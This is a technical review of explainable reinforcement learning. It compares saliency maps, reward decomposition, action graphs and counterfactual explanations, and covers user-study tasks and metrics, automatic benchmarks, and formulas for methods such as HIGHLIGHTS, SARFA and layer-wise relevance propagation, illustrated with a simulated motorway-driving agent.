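# Matching explanations of reinforcement learning agents to user tasks: saliency maps, action graphs and combined explanations

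## Reinforcement learning agents and explanations of single decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions it learns to act in ways that earn more total reward. The method became famous for playing games such as Go and Dota 2, and researchers also apply it to driving and power grids. Most current agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and a person cannot tell from the network's parameters why the agent chose one action over another.

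Explainable reinforcement learning is a research field that tries to explain why agents act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. Many methods explain one decision at a time, with a heat map of the agent's input, a graph of what an action causes, a chart of expected rewards, or a comparison with an action that the agent didn't choose. People want such explanations for different purposes. One person may need to predict the agent's next move, while another may need to find out its goal or why it keeps crashing. One kind of explanation probably doesn't serve all these purposes equally well, but few experiments have tested this.

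### A car with five actions

Several user studies rely on the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, a simulated motorway in which the agent drives one car along a straight road with several lanes and other traffic. The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of its own car and the vehicles nearby. At each step the agent picks one of five *actions*: lane left, idle, lane right, faster or slower. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to what happens. By default the car earns 0.4 for driving at full speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right-most lane, and it loses 1 in a collision.

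Changing the reward values changes how an agent drives. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained three driving agents to test COViz, a method that shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen another action. One agent earned 8 for driving in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for high speed. Another earned 8 for high speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right-most lane. Every agent lost 3 in a crash. The road is a convenient test because it has no destination and so no single correct way to drive. A person has to work out what each agent prioritizes from its driving and the explanation.

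A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A good policy has to look past the next reward, since a lane change that earns little now may open up a clear road. The motorway agents therefore learn a *Q-value* for each action in each state: the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. For a policy π, a state s and an action a,

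Q^π(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, E is the average over everything that might happen on the road, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 8 counts as 8 on the first step, 7.2 on the second, and about 2.8 on the eleventh.

After each training step, the agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state, then moves its old Q-value estimate for the action it took partway toward that sum. Once training ends, it takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call such methods value-based and distinguish them from policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly and can handle continuous choices such as a steering angle. An explanation that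 needs a Q-value for every action suits a value-based agent with five actions but is harder to apply to an agent that chooses a steering angle.

### One decision or the whole policy

Suppose an agent is driving a car in the second lane from the right, comes up behind a slower vehicle, and moves into the right-most lane. A *local explanation* deals with that one decision in that state. A *policy summary* is a set of clips or states selected to show how the agent behaves overall, such as when it merges, overtakes or brakes in dense traffic. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates the contrast with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation would give the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to one patient, while a summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

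Nobody can watch an agent in every state, so a summary is only as good as its selection. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst action available,

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

and shows the states with the largest gaps. On an empty road all five actions are worth about the same and the gap is small. Close behind a slower vehicle, one wrong action may end the drive. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the score is sensitive to the number of actions, and that it rests on the agent's own Q-values, which can be inexact. Newer summaries need not consist of clips at all. In 2026 Admoni, Hallak and colleagues presented SySLLM, a framework in which a large language model writes the summary as text.

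Experiments often show local explanations and summaries together. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed people local explanations in states that HIGHLIGHTS had picked. Amitai and colleagues likewise showed four selected scenarios for each agent. The results for local explanations in such studies therefore depend partly on which states were chosen.

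### Splitting a Q-value into types of reward

If moving right has a Q-value of 71 and accelerating has one of 65, the agent will move right. The two totals give no hint why. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, took up an idea that earlier researchers had used to speed up learning and turned it into an explanation. In *reward decomposition* the designer names a set C of reward types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type. The total is their sum:

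Q(s, a) = Σ_{c∈C} Q_c(s, a)

Q_c(s, a) counts only future reward of type c. The agent still acts on the total, and a user sees the parts as *reward bars*, one for each type. Take some made-up figures for the car behind the slower vehicle, on the scale of an agent that earns most in the right-most lane:

| Reward type | Lane right | Faster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 6 | 4 | +2 |
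| High speed | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Right-most lane | 62 | 54 | +8 |
| Collision | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Total Q-value | 71 | 65 | +6 |

The last column shows that the agent gives up 5 in speed and gains 8 by reaching the right-most lane sooner. Juozapaitis and colleagues call such a column a reward difference explanation. It becomes hard to read with many reward types (an agent that played Dota 2 had more than ten), so they also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, plus the disadvantages that make every advantage in that set necessary. In the table, the disadvantages total 5. The right-most lane alone outweighs them, so the explanation needs only two bars, the right-most lane in favour and speed against.

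How the designer divides the reward affects what the user can learn. Amitai and colleagues gave their agents three components, one for each positive reward, so the crash penalty had no separate bar.

When an agent estimates each type of reward separately, the accuracy of those estimates depends partly on how it is trained. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) trains each component as though the agent would go on to pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that this can fail badly. In a small grid world, their HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. For every other move, the gold component was calculated as if the agent would then fetch gold, and the treasure component as if it would take the treasure, so the total included both rewards. Their proposed remedy, decomposed reward Q-learning,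 updates every component on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They proved that the components then converge to the correct values, at least when the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action.

This matters for the user studies because Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, and Amitai and colleagues describe the same architecture. Septon and colleagues checked that agents trained with HRA learned about as well on the motorway as agents trained on an undivided reward. That makes a failure like the one in the grid world unlikely, but the parts can be wrong even when the driving is good. Septon and colleagues also see an advantage in reward decomposition because the parts belong to the agent's own decision model, whereas a saliency map comes from an analysis after training. They are right about the choice of action,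 since the agent adds up the parts and acts on the sum. However, the bars may still mislead as a forecast of the reward the agent will receive.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Reward bars for two actions compare the action the agent took with one it did not take. Researchers use the word *counterfactual* for two further comparisons, and a user can learn different things from each.

A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action in the same state. Suppose the car is again behind the slower vehicle. The simulator makes it accelerate, then returns control to the policy, and the user watches where the car ends up. COViz shows this alternative beside what actually happened.

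Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a *counterfactual state* as a minimal change to the state that leads the agent to take another action under the same policy. In their example from the game Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it moves right if one enemy is missing. For the motorway, a counterfactual state might leave out the slower vehicle, so that the car accelerates instead of moving right. Producing such a state is more complicated than forcing an action. Olson and colleagues train a generative network to draw game frames. They then search a compressed representation of the current frame for the nearest point at which the agent would switch to the other action, and convert that point back into a picture.

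A counterfactual outcome shows consequences but not which features of the traffic prompted the choice. Like a saliency map, a counterfactual state identifies such a feature, but it shows little about consequences. Olson and colleagues state that they do not focus on the long-term effects of following a policy. Gajcin and Dusparic add that a generated state can look very similar to the real one yet be many steps away from it in play, which may make it useless to the person who asked.

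Researchers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" in different ways. Gajcin and Dusparic call an explanation "contrastive" if it compares the results of two actions, and "counterfactual" if it changes the causes of a decision. They count the agent's goal, its preferred objective, outside events and social expectations among these causes, as well as features of the state. Saulières also defines a counterfactual explanation by a change to the input, a definition that would exclude COViz. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative actions that would have led to a better result, whereas COViz shows the agent's second-best action regardless of the result. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers had so far applied methods that change the state only in simple settings such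 as grid worlds and Atari games.

### The question that COViz left open

For the car's move to the right, the main kinds of local explanation answer these questions:

| Explanation | Question | What a user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | What is the agent responding to? | A picture of the input in which the slower vehicle ahead is bright |
| Action graph | What does the action lead to? | Arrows from the lane change to the car's new lane, and from there to the reward for the right-most lane |
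| Reward bars | What does the agent expect to gain? | A tall bar for the right-most lane and a short one for speed |
| Counterfactual outcome | What would have happened otherwise? | A clip of the car accelerating in its old lane |

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, observe that a person looking at a reward bar may then want to know which parts of the input mattered most for its value, which a saliency map can show. Amitai and colleagues paired reward bars, to answer "why?", with counterfactual outcomes, to answer "what if?". People who saw both judged the agents' preferences more accurately than people who saw either alone.

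That result covers one pair of explanations and one task, judging which of two types of reward an agent values more. The paper leaves it to future work to find out "which explanation types are most useful for different user tasks" and to try combinations with saliency maps, action graphs and other local explanations. Amitai and colleagues left saliency maps out of their own studies because an earlier experiment had found them less helpful, and action graphs because causal explanations typically need extra information, such as a causal graph of the domain.

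They use "action graphs" to mean the causal graphs of Madumal and colleagues, whose papers they cite for the term. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *action influence graph* for a graph in which the nodes are state variables, each edge belongs to an action, and the end nodes are sources of reward. A companion paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extends the approach to later actions that the current action makes possible. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) also uses "action graph" for this work. More broadly, the term also fits *policy graphs*, whose nodes are groups of states and whose edges show where the agent's actions take it next.

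Experiments that could answer the question have been slow to appear. Two years after COViz, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) still described comparative evaluations as limited and noted that earlier research had mostly asked people to predict the agent's next action.

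## What users need explanations for, and how success is measured

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) divides the uses of explanations into debugging and teaming. Debugging includes checks before release and investigations after a failure, and teaming is when people and agents act together. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to decide on an explanation's purpose and audience, then measure whether it changes what people do.

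Existing methods cover users' questions unevenly. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three earlier surveys and sorted the papers by the question each method answers. It counted 192 papers on an agent's overall policy and 105 on single actions, but only three on what the agent is trying to achieve. Users who want to know an agent's goal will usually have to infer it from an explanation designed to answer another question.

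### Eight tasks in one small world

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their measures with a grid world of farmers, soldiers and skeletons. Farmers grow crops, soldiers protect the farmers, and skeletons try to kill everyone else. The agent controls one soldier. In the example scene, a skeleton threatens the only farmer, and the soldier steps north to protect them. The table uses this scene to illustrate the main tasks in the literature. Its questions about preferences, faults and the choice between agents are adapted from tasks in other experiments.

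| Task | Question about the soldier | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Will it go north, south, east or west, or attack? | The action that the policy chooses (north) |
| Sub-goal prediction | Is it about to cross the nearest bridge, kill the skeleton in front of it or go to the skeletons' cave? | A label that researchers gave the scene by hand (cross the bridge) |
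| Goal identification | Is its goal to protect the farmer, only to kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible? | The reward function from its training (protect the farmer) |
| Preference identification | Does it value protecting farmers more than killing skeletons? | The weights in its reward function |
| Finding a flawed agent | Is something wrong with this soldier, and what? | A fault that the researchers know about |
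| Choosing between agents | Which of these two soldiers is better? | The agent that ranks higher on a stated standard |
| Changing the state | What would make it attack: removing the nearest skeleton, removing the farther bridge or moving the farmer? | A change after which the policy does attack (moving the farmer three tiles closer) |
| Teamwork | None; the person plays the farmer | No single answer; researchers record the team's score or its conflicts |

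In most of these tasks, the participant sees a picture or clip of the agent with an explanation and picks an answer from a list.

An explanation that works well for one task isn't necessarily good in general. Suppose the explanation is a chart of the soldier's Q-values, with the tallest bar for north. Anyone who can read the chart will predict the next action, but the chart reveals little about the goal, since a soldier whose only goal was to kill skeletons might also go north. A description of the rewards the soldier expects from now until the end of the game shows the goal better than the next action. If most of those rewards come from keeping the farmer alive, the goal is clear, but several first steps could lead to it. For the question about changing the state, Gyevnar and Towers suggest identifying the parts of the scene that most influenced the decision.

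### What each task can test

Next-action prediction is the easiest task to set up, because researchers only need to run the policy in a set of states and record its actions. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, showed people three frames from a Pac-Man game, either as screenshots or as saliency maps, and asked which of the feasible directions Pac-Man would take. Participants also circled the elements they thought had influenced the move, which is useful because a person can predict the right direction for the wrong reason. Researchers can make the task harder by asking for the next several actions, or for the action the agent ranks lowest.

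Gyevnar and Towers see several drawbacks to asking users to predict an agent's actions. A list of possible answers becomes unmanageable when the agent has very many actions or a continuous range of them, and some actions are easy to guess without any explanation. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so predicting one of them shows little about the larger plan.

In a prediction task, the explanation also must not name the action, but some explanations, such as COViz, have to. Researchers can instead give the explanation after the prediction and test whether people do better on later decisions, as Anderson, Dodge and colleagues did in their study of saliency maps and reward bars. This design measures what people learn about the agent over time, but it cannot show whether an explanation makes the current decision clearer.

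Goal identification requires users to look further ahead, to the goal the agent was trained to pursue. Researchers know which goal they rewarded, but they have to write several distinct reward functions and train an agent on each. The explanation cannot state the goal, because that would give away the answer. Training can also fall short. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes pursued their learned goals badly, so a participant who judges such an agent sensibly from its behaviour may still answer incorrectly. Sub-goal prediction suits long tasks better, and an explanation can include both the next action and the final goal without giving away the answer. However, there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so the correct answer depends on a researcher's interpretation of the scene.

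Preference identification requires users to compare rewards. In the Pac-Man version by Septon and colleagues, participants learned what power pills, cherries and ghosts were worth in the game, and that different agents might weight these differently. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) asked people to pick an agent's two most important sources of reward from a list. The correct answer is again determined by how the agent was trained, and a heavily weighted reward may barely show in the agent's behaviour if it seldom has a chance to earn that reward.

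Finding a flawed agent is the task closest to what developers do. *ACTER* (2024) describes a user study of motorway driving in which participants saw car crashes with explanations and tried to identify and correct the failure. One kind of explanation gave alternative actions that would have changed the outcome, while the other only identified the actions responsible for it.

In one case from industry, an explanation succeeded by helping engineers find a bug. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a bot in the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that attacked twice before a special move, where an expert attacks once. The researchers calculated how much each feature of the state had pushed the bot towards or away from the special move. The feature that held it back most was a marker that the move was unavailable. The marker was wrong because a programming bug stopped the game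 interface from registering that the bot was still on the ground after an attack. Once the engineers fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert sequence.

Some faults appear only across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of all requests. Each time, the song is a reasonable choice, and a local explanation would show nothing wrong.

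When study participants choose between agents, researchers have to define "better" beforehand. Towers and colleagues describe a design in which researchers rank reward functions from sensible to irrational, train an agent on each, and ask participants which of two agents they think is better. No single way of driving on a motorway is correct, so researchers have to rely on their own judgement to rank reward functions for that task.

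Researchers can get a reliable answer to the question about changing the state by editing the scene and running the policy again. Finding the smallest change that works takes far more computation. A counterfactual state is itself an answer to this question, so the task is a poor test of counterfactual explanations.

When a person and an agent work as a team, explanations are judged by how well the team performs. An explanation might warn the person playing the farmer that the soldier will cross the bridge because a skeleton is approaching, so that the farmer can move closer. Researchers can record the final score, but a team may score well without any explanation. They can also count how often the partners block each other or attempt the same job. Gyevnar and Towers think such conflicts are more relevant in practice but difficult to measure.

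### Scores against chance

Accuracy should be compared with the rate expected from guessing. An accuracy of 40% is good when there are ten equally likely answers, but worse than guessing when there are two. Guessing gives 50% on a choice between two agents, 25% on a list of four goals and 20% on the five motorway actions. A person who guesses on four questions with four options each has a 68% chance of getting at least one right. If researchers ask for the two most important rewards out of five, a guess is right one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs.

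These figures are based on the assumption that every answer is equally likely, but agents usually take some actions more often than others. In the data that Xiong and colleagues collected from the game Flappy Bird, the agent did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped. A participant who always predicted "do nothing" would be correct about 91% of the time without understanding the agent. Researchers can balance the test states across actions or compare participants' scores with the score from always predicting the most common action. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, because people may already do better than chance by watching the agent, or may favour certain answers.

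When an agent has many possible actions, predicting its choice can be so hard that almost everyone fails. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict an agent's moves in a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. On four successive predictions, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people were right. Blind guessing would have produced two or three correct answers each time, so the second and third results are no better than chance. On the second prediction, however, 62% of participants chose the same square, which the agent ranked among its best four. Scoring answers only as right or wrong gives that choice no more credit than a random wrong square.

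Koujalgi and colleagues propose partial credit based on the agent's own values. If the agent takes action a* and the participant predicts a, the loss in value is

L = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

The car behind the slower vehicle has a Q-value of 71 for moving right and 65 for accelerating, so someone who predicts acceleration loses 6. A related measure uses the difference in rank, which helps when the values have no obvious meaning. The gain in the original experiment was small. Right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant differences between groups given different explanations, while the loss in rank showed one, on the first prediction (p = 0.04). Partial credit also doesn't help when a question is too easy, as with the fourth move, which won the game and which nearly everyone saw.

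### Satisfaction, confidence and trust

All the scores so far are *objective measures*, meaning that researchers check an answer or a result against something they can verify. A *subjective measure* records what participants think of the explanation or of their own understanding. Qing and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues use the terms differently. They also class people's predictions as subjective, because the predictions come from people, and reserve "objective" for measures that need no participants.

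Ratings are common and easy to collect. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) followed a series of prediction tasks with five-point questions on satisfaction, usefulness, trust and several other qualities. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports that participants rated its causal models of single decisions on how well they aided understanding of the agents, how satisfying they were and whether they contained enough information, with averages between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. It concludes that participants found the explanations highly effective. The ratings support that conclusion as a claim about how participants felt, but they don't measure whether participants understood the agents.

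Users' ratings can overstate or understate how well an explanation works. In the goal identification study by Towers and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy, and many were overconfident. Huber and colleagues found that counterfactual states helped people understand the agents' strategies but left them dissatisfied. Participants who saw no explanation were significantly more satisfied than those in one of the two groups that did.

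More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. In an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn that a plausible explanation unconnected to the agent's decision process may raise trust without good reason.

Ratings are still worth collecting alongside objective scores because they can show whether people would want to use an explanation and whether their confidence rises when they are right. Studies also commonly measure response time. Gyevnar and Towers treat it as a noisy indicator of mental effort, while Koujalgi and colleagues left it out because it would penalize people who read all the information before answering.

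### Studies with people and benchmarks without them

Most research on explainable reinforcement learning doesn't include tests with users. Towers and colleagues report that only 16 of the 74 papers in a 2024 survey by Milani and colleagues included a user study. The share may be much lower across explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, though its keyword search probably missed some.

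Cost is one reason to limit human evaluation. Xiong and colleagues add that results depend on the testers' skill and that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on their judgement may reward persuasive explanations over accurate ones. Their alternative, XRL-Bench, is an automatic benchmark with trained agents in six games, seven methods that score how important each state feature is, and five evaluation measures.

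Four of these measures test fidelity, meaning how well the importance scores match what drives the agent. Two of them replace features with a fixed value such as zero and record how often the agent still chooses the same action. The choice should change when the important features disappear and survive when the unimportant ones do. Two others add a little random noise to the important or the unimportant features. For important features, the measure is

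PGI = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|]

where f is the agent's output, x the original state and x′ the state with noise in its most important features. A large value is good. The fifth measure tests stability, that is, how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly.

Such tests are repeatable and need no volunteers, but they do not always agree. In Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart, Xiong and colleagues' own method ranked first of seven on both masking measures but sixth on PGI. They attribute this to the uncertainty that random noise introduces. Masking also has a weakness, because setting features to zero can create a state that never occurs in play.

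XRL-Bench also covers only explanations that score features of the state, such as saliency maps. It excludes action graphs, reward bars and counterfactual outcomes, and it doesn't test whether people would understand the scores. To compare different types of explanation, Rachum and colleagues recommend user studies with objective measures of success.

A newer benchmark comes closer to a user task by using a language model as the participant. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, trained three agents with different priorities in the open-world game Crafter and wrote 41 scenarios, each with a question about an agent. A language model reads an explanation and makes five predictions about what the agent would do in altered states, which the benchmark checks by running the agent. Explanations that a language model wrote without a structured procedure scored 0.99 out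 of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions from them came true. When the system tested its claims on the agent before answering, the figure rose to 46%. Because the tests depend on what each explanation claims, an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test than an ambitious account of the agent's plans. A person might also draw different predictions from the same text than the language model does.

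## How saliency maps of an agent's input are computed

A saliency map scores each part of an agent's input by how strongly that part affects one of the network's outputs. If the input is a picture, the scores form a heat map over it. The output may be the Q-value of the chosen action, the scores of all the actions together, or an estimate of how good the situation is. Two correct maps of the same frame can therefore look quite different if they are computed for different outputs.

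Saulières separates *model-agnostic* methods, which treat the agent as a black box, from *model-specific* ones, which rely on a particular type of policy. A black-box method needs only *forward passes*, in which it runs the network on altered inputs and reads the outputs. Other methods use a *backward pass*, which works back through the network from the output to the input.

| Method | What it needs from the agent | Cost of one map |
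|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A differentiable network and access to its internals | One forward and one backward pass |
| Blurring or covering patches | Outputs for altered inputs | One forward pass per patch, often hundreds |
| Removing objects | Outputs, and a way to find and erase each object | About one forward pass per object |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Access to the internals and a rule for each type of layer | Roughly one forward and one backward pass |
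| Built-in attention | A network designed and trained with attention | Almost nothing beyond running the agent |
| Shapley values | Outputs, and a record of the states the agent visits | Doubles with each extra feature unless approximated |

### Gradients

The simplest map shows how much the Q-value would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. For the current state s₀ and the chosen action a, it is

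w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, evaluated at s = s₀

which is one slope per pixel. Iyer and colleagues, who ran the Pac-Man prediction study, explain it as a linear approximation. Close to s₀, Q(s, a) is roughly wᵀs + b, so the pixels with the largest slopes have the most influence. One backward pass gives all the slopes at once.

A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. If the car's input were a picture of the road, the gradient would show how the Q-value changes when one pixel of the slower vehicle turns a shade darker. A person more likely wants to know what would happen if the vehicle weren't there. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) write that following the gradient tends to change the image in ways that are unrealistic and have no physical meaning. In Ms. Pac-Man, Iyer and colleagues found that the gradient map highlighted a vague region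 without making clear which objects mattered.

### Blurring one patch at a time

*Perturbation* methods alter part of the input and measure how the output changes. Covering a patch with a grey square is the obvious way to do it, but the square adds edges and a colour that the network may respond to. Greydanus and colleagues blur the patch instead. For a point (i, j) in the current frame I, they blend the frame with a blurred copy of itself, A(I):

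I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out as a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. If the patch contains the ball in Pong, the blur smears the ball and makes its exact position uncertain. The score of the point is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

The outputs π_u are *logits*, the raw scores that the network computes for the actions before converting them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. They score every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the resulting map, so an 80-by-80 frame needs 256 blurred copies instead of 6,400.

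Their agents also have a memory of earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current one, which makes a map harder to interpret. In Pong, a strong agent's map was bright around its own paddle and showed almost nothing at the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball moves predictably, so the agent needs little new information about it. This is plausible, but a map can't confirm it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, conclude from experiments on Atari games that saliency maps are better suited to exploring than to explaining.

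Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe three older methods that researchers borrowed from image classification. *Occlusion sensitivity* slides a coloured square across the frame and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls. *RISE* hides many random parts of the frame at once. With N random masks M₁ to M_N, each of which leaves a pixel visible with probability p, the score of pixel λ is

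S(λ) = (1/pN) Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where q is the Q-value of the originally chosen action. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. *LIME* divides the frame into segments of similar pixels, deletes different combinations of segments, and fits a simple model to the resulting Q-values. The weights of that model are the scores.

Run times depend mostly on how fine the map is. On a single graphics card, Huber and colleagues needed about 11 seconds per map to cover the frame one pixel at a time, and under 3 seconds with patches two pixels wide. Blurring took about 23 seconds at a radius of one pixel but only 0.3 seconds at a radius of ten. RISE took about 5 seconds with 3,000 masks. LIME's run time varied the most, reaching 34 seconds with one way of segmenting the frame. These times are acceptable for a few selected frames, but the finest settings are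 too slow for a live display.

### Removing whole objects

People think about ghosts and cherries more readily than about patches of pixels. Iyer and colleagues therefore remove one object at a time. They find the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the frame and notes where it fits. They then paint over the object with the background colour, which gives a new state s_o, and score the object by

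w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

The score is positive if the object raises the agent's expected reward and negative if the object lowers it. The blur score doesn't show this direction because squaring removes the sign. Iyer and colleagues count two forward passes per object, but the original frame needs only one pass, so k objects can be scored in k + 1 passes. The method suits old video games, where a few templates cover every object and the background is plain. A camera image of a real road would need a much better object detector and a realistic way to fill the gap left by a removed object.

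The formula also uses only the Q-value of the chosen action. In the earlier example, the car moves right, with a Q-value of 71, instead of accelerating, with a Q-value of 65. If removing the slower vehicle raised the Q-value of accelerating to 74 and left that of moving right at 71, the car would accelerate. The vehicle is therefore the reason for the lane change, but its score is 71 − 71 = 0.

### SARFA: comparing the chosen action with the others

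In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), a score that takes the other actions into account. In their main example, a chess position, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. Puri and colleagues want the saliency map to leave out two pieces that other scores mark as important. One is White's queen, which has no part in the tactic. Removing it makes every move worse, so both the blur score and Iyer and colleagues' score mark it. The other is a black pawn. Removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the chosen move, so a score that adds up changes over all moves marks it.

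SARFA removes a feature, which turns the state s into s′, and looks up the Q-values in both. A softmax turns the Q-values into shares that sum to 1. For the chosen action â, the share and its drop are

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The drop Δp measures *specificity*. If removing the feature changes every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

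The second part, *relevance*, leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest:

P_rem(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_{a′≠â} exp Q(s, a′), for a ≠ â

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then shows how much the removal rearranges the remaining actions:

D_KL = Σ_{a≠â} P_rem(s′, a) · ln[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

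K is 1 if the remaining actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The appendix to Huber and colleagues' benchmark gives K as the divergence itself. This would raise the scores of the features SARFA is meant to suppress, so implementations should use Puri and colleagues' definition.

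The table compares three objects for an example agent that has three actions with Q-values of (2, 1, 0) and chooses action 1. Greydanus and colleagues use the squared change in logits, but the table uses the squared change in Q-values.

| Object removed | New Q-values | Half the squared change | Drop in the chosen Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 |
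| B | (2, 0, 2) | 2.5 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.547 | 0.29 |
| C | (0, −1, −2) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The squared change ranks B far above A, but B's entire 2.5 comes from actions the agent did not take. Removing B lowers the Q-value of action 2 by 1 and raises that of action 3 by 2, while removing A changes only the chosen action's Q-value. In SARFA, the chosen action's share falls from 0.665 to 0.422 without A and to 0.468 without B, so A has the larger Δp. The remaining actions' shares, 0.731 and 0.269, stay the same without A but become 0.119 and 0.881 without B, a divergence of 0.829. This divergence lowers B's score to 0.29, from the 0.33 it would have if K were 1. Object C behaves like the white queen. It has the largest squared change and the largest drop in the chosen Q-value, but its SARFA score is 0.

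Whether B should score lower depends on what the user wants to know. B is the agent's reason for avoiding action 3, because without B that action would be as good as action 1. A user who asks "why not action 3?" therefore needs to see B, but the relevance term lowers its score. The slower vehicle on the motorway matters in the same way, because it makes accelerating worse. If moving right and accelerating were the only actions, the vehicle would score 0.97, because there would be no other actions whose relative values could change. With all five actions, it would probably score somewhat lower.

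The scale of the rewards also affects SARFA scores, because the softmax exaggerates large gaps between Q-values. With Q-values of 71 and 65, moving right has a share of 99.8%. If removing an object halves the gap, that share falls only to 95.3%, and the object scores 0.09. Dividing every reward by ten would not change how the agent drives, but it would raise the score to 0.13. SARFA scores are therefore safer for ranking objects within one decision than for comparing agents trained on different rewards.

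SARFA requires only Q-values, so Puri and colleagues could apply it to Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves and has no gradient to compute. They removed pieces in chess and stones in Go, and blurred patches in Atari games. When removing a piece changes which moves are legal, they compare only the moves legal in both positions. They list several limits. The method can't mark an empty square as important, although a chess move often depends on an open file. Removal can create impossible states, such as a board without a king (which they exclude) or Pong without a paddle. Because SARFA removes one feature at a time, it misses features that can substitute for each other, such as two rooks guarding the same square, where removing either one may change nothing.

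### Passing relevance back through the network

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then repeats this until it reaches the input. In its basic form, neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j

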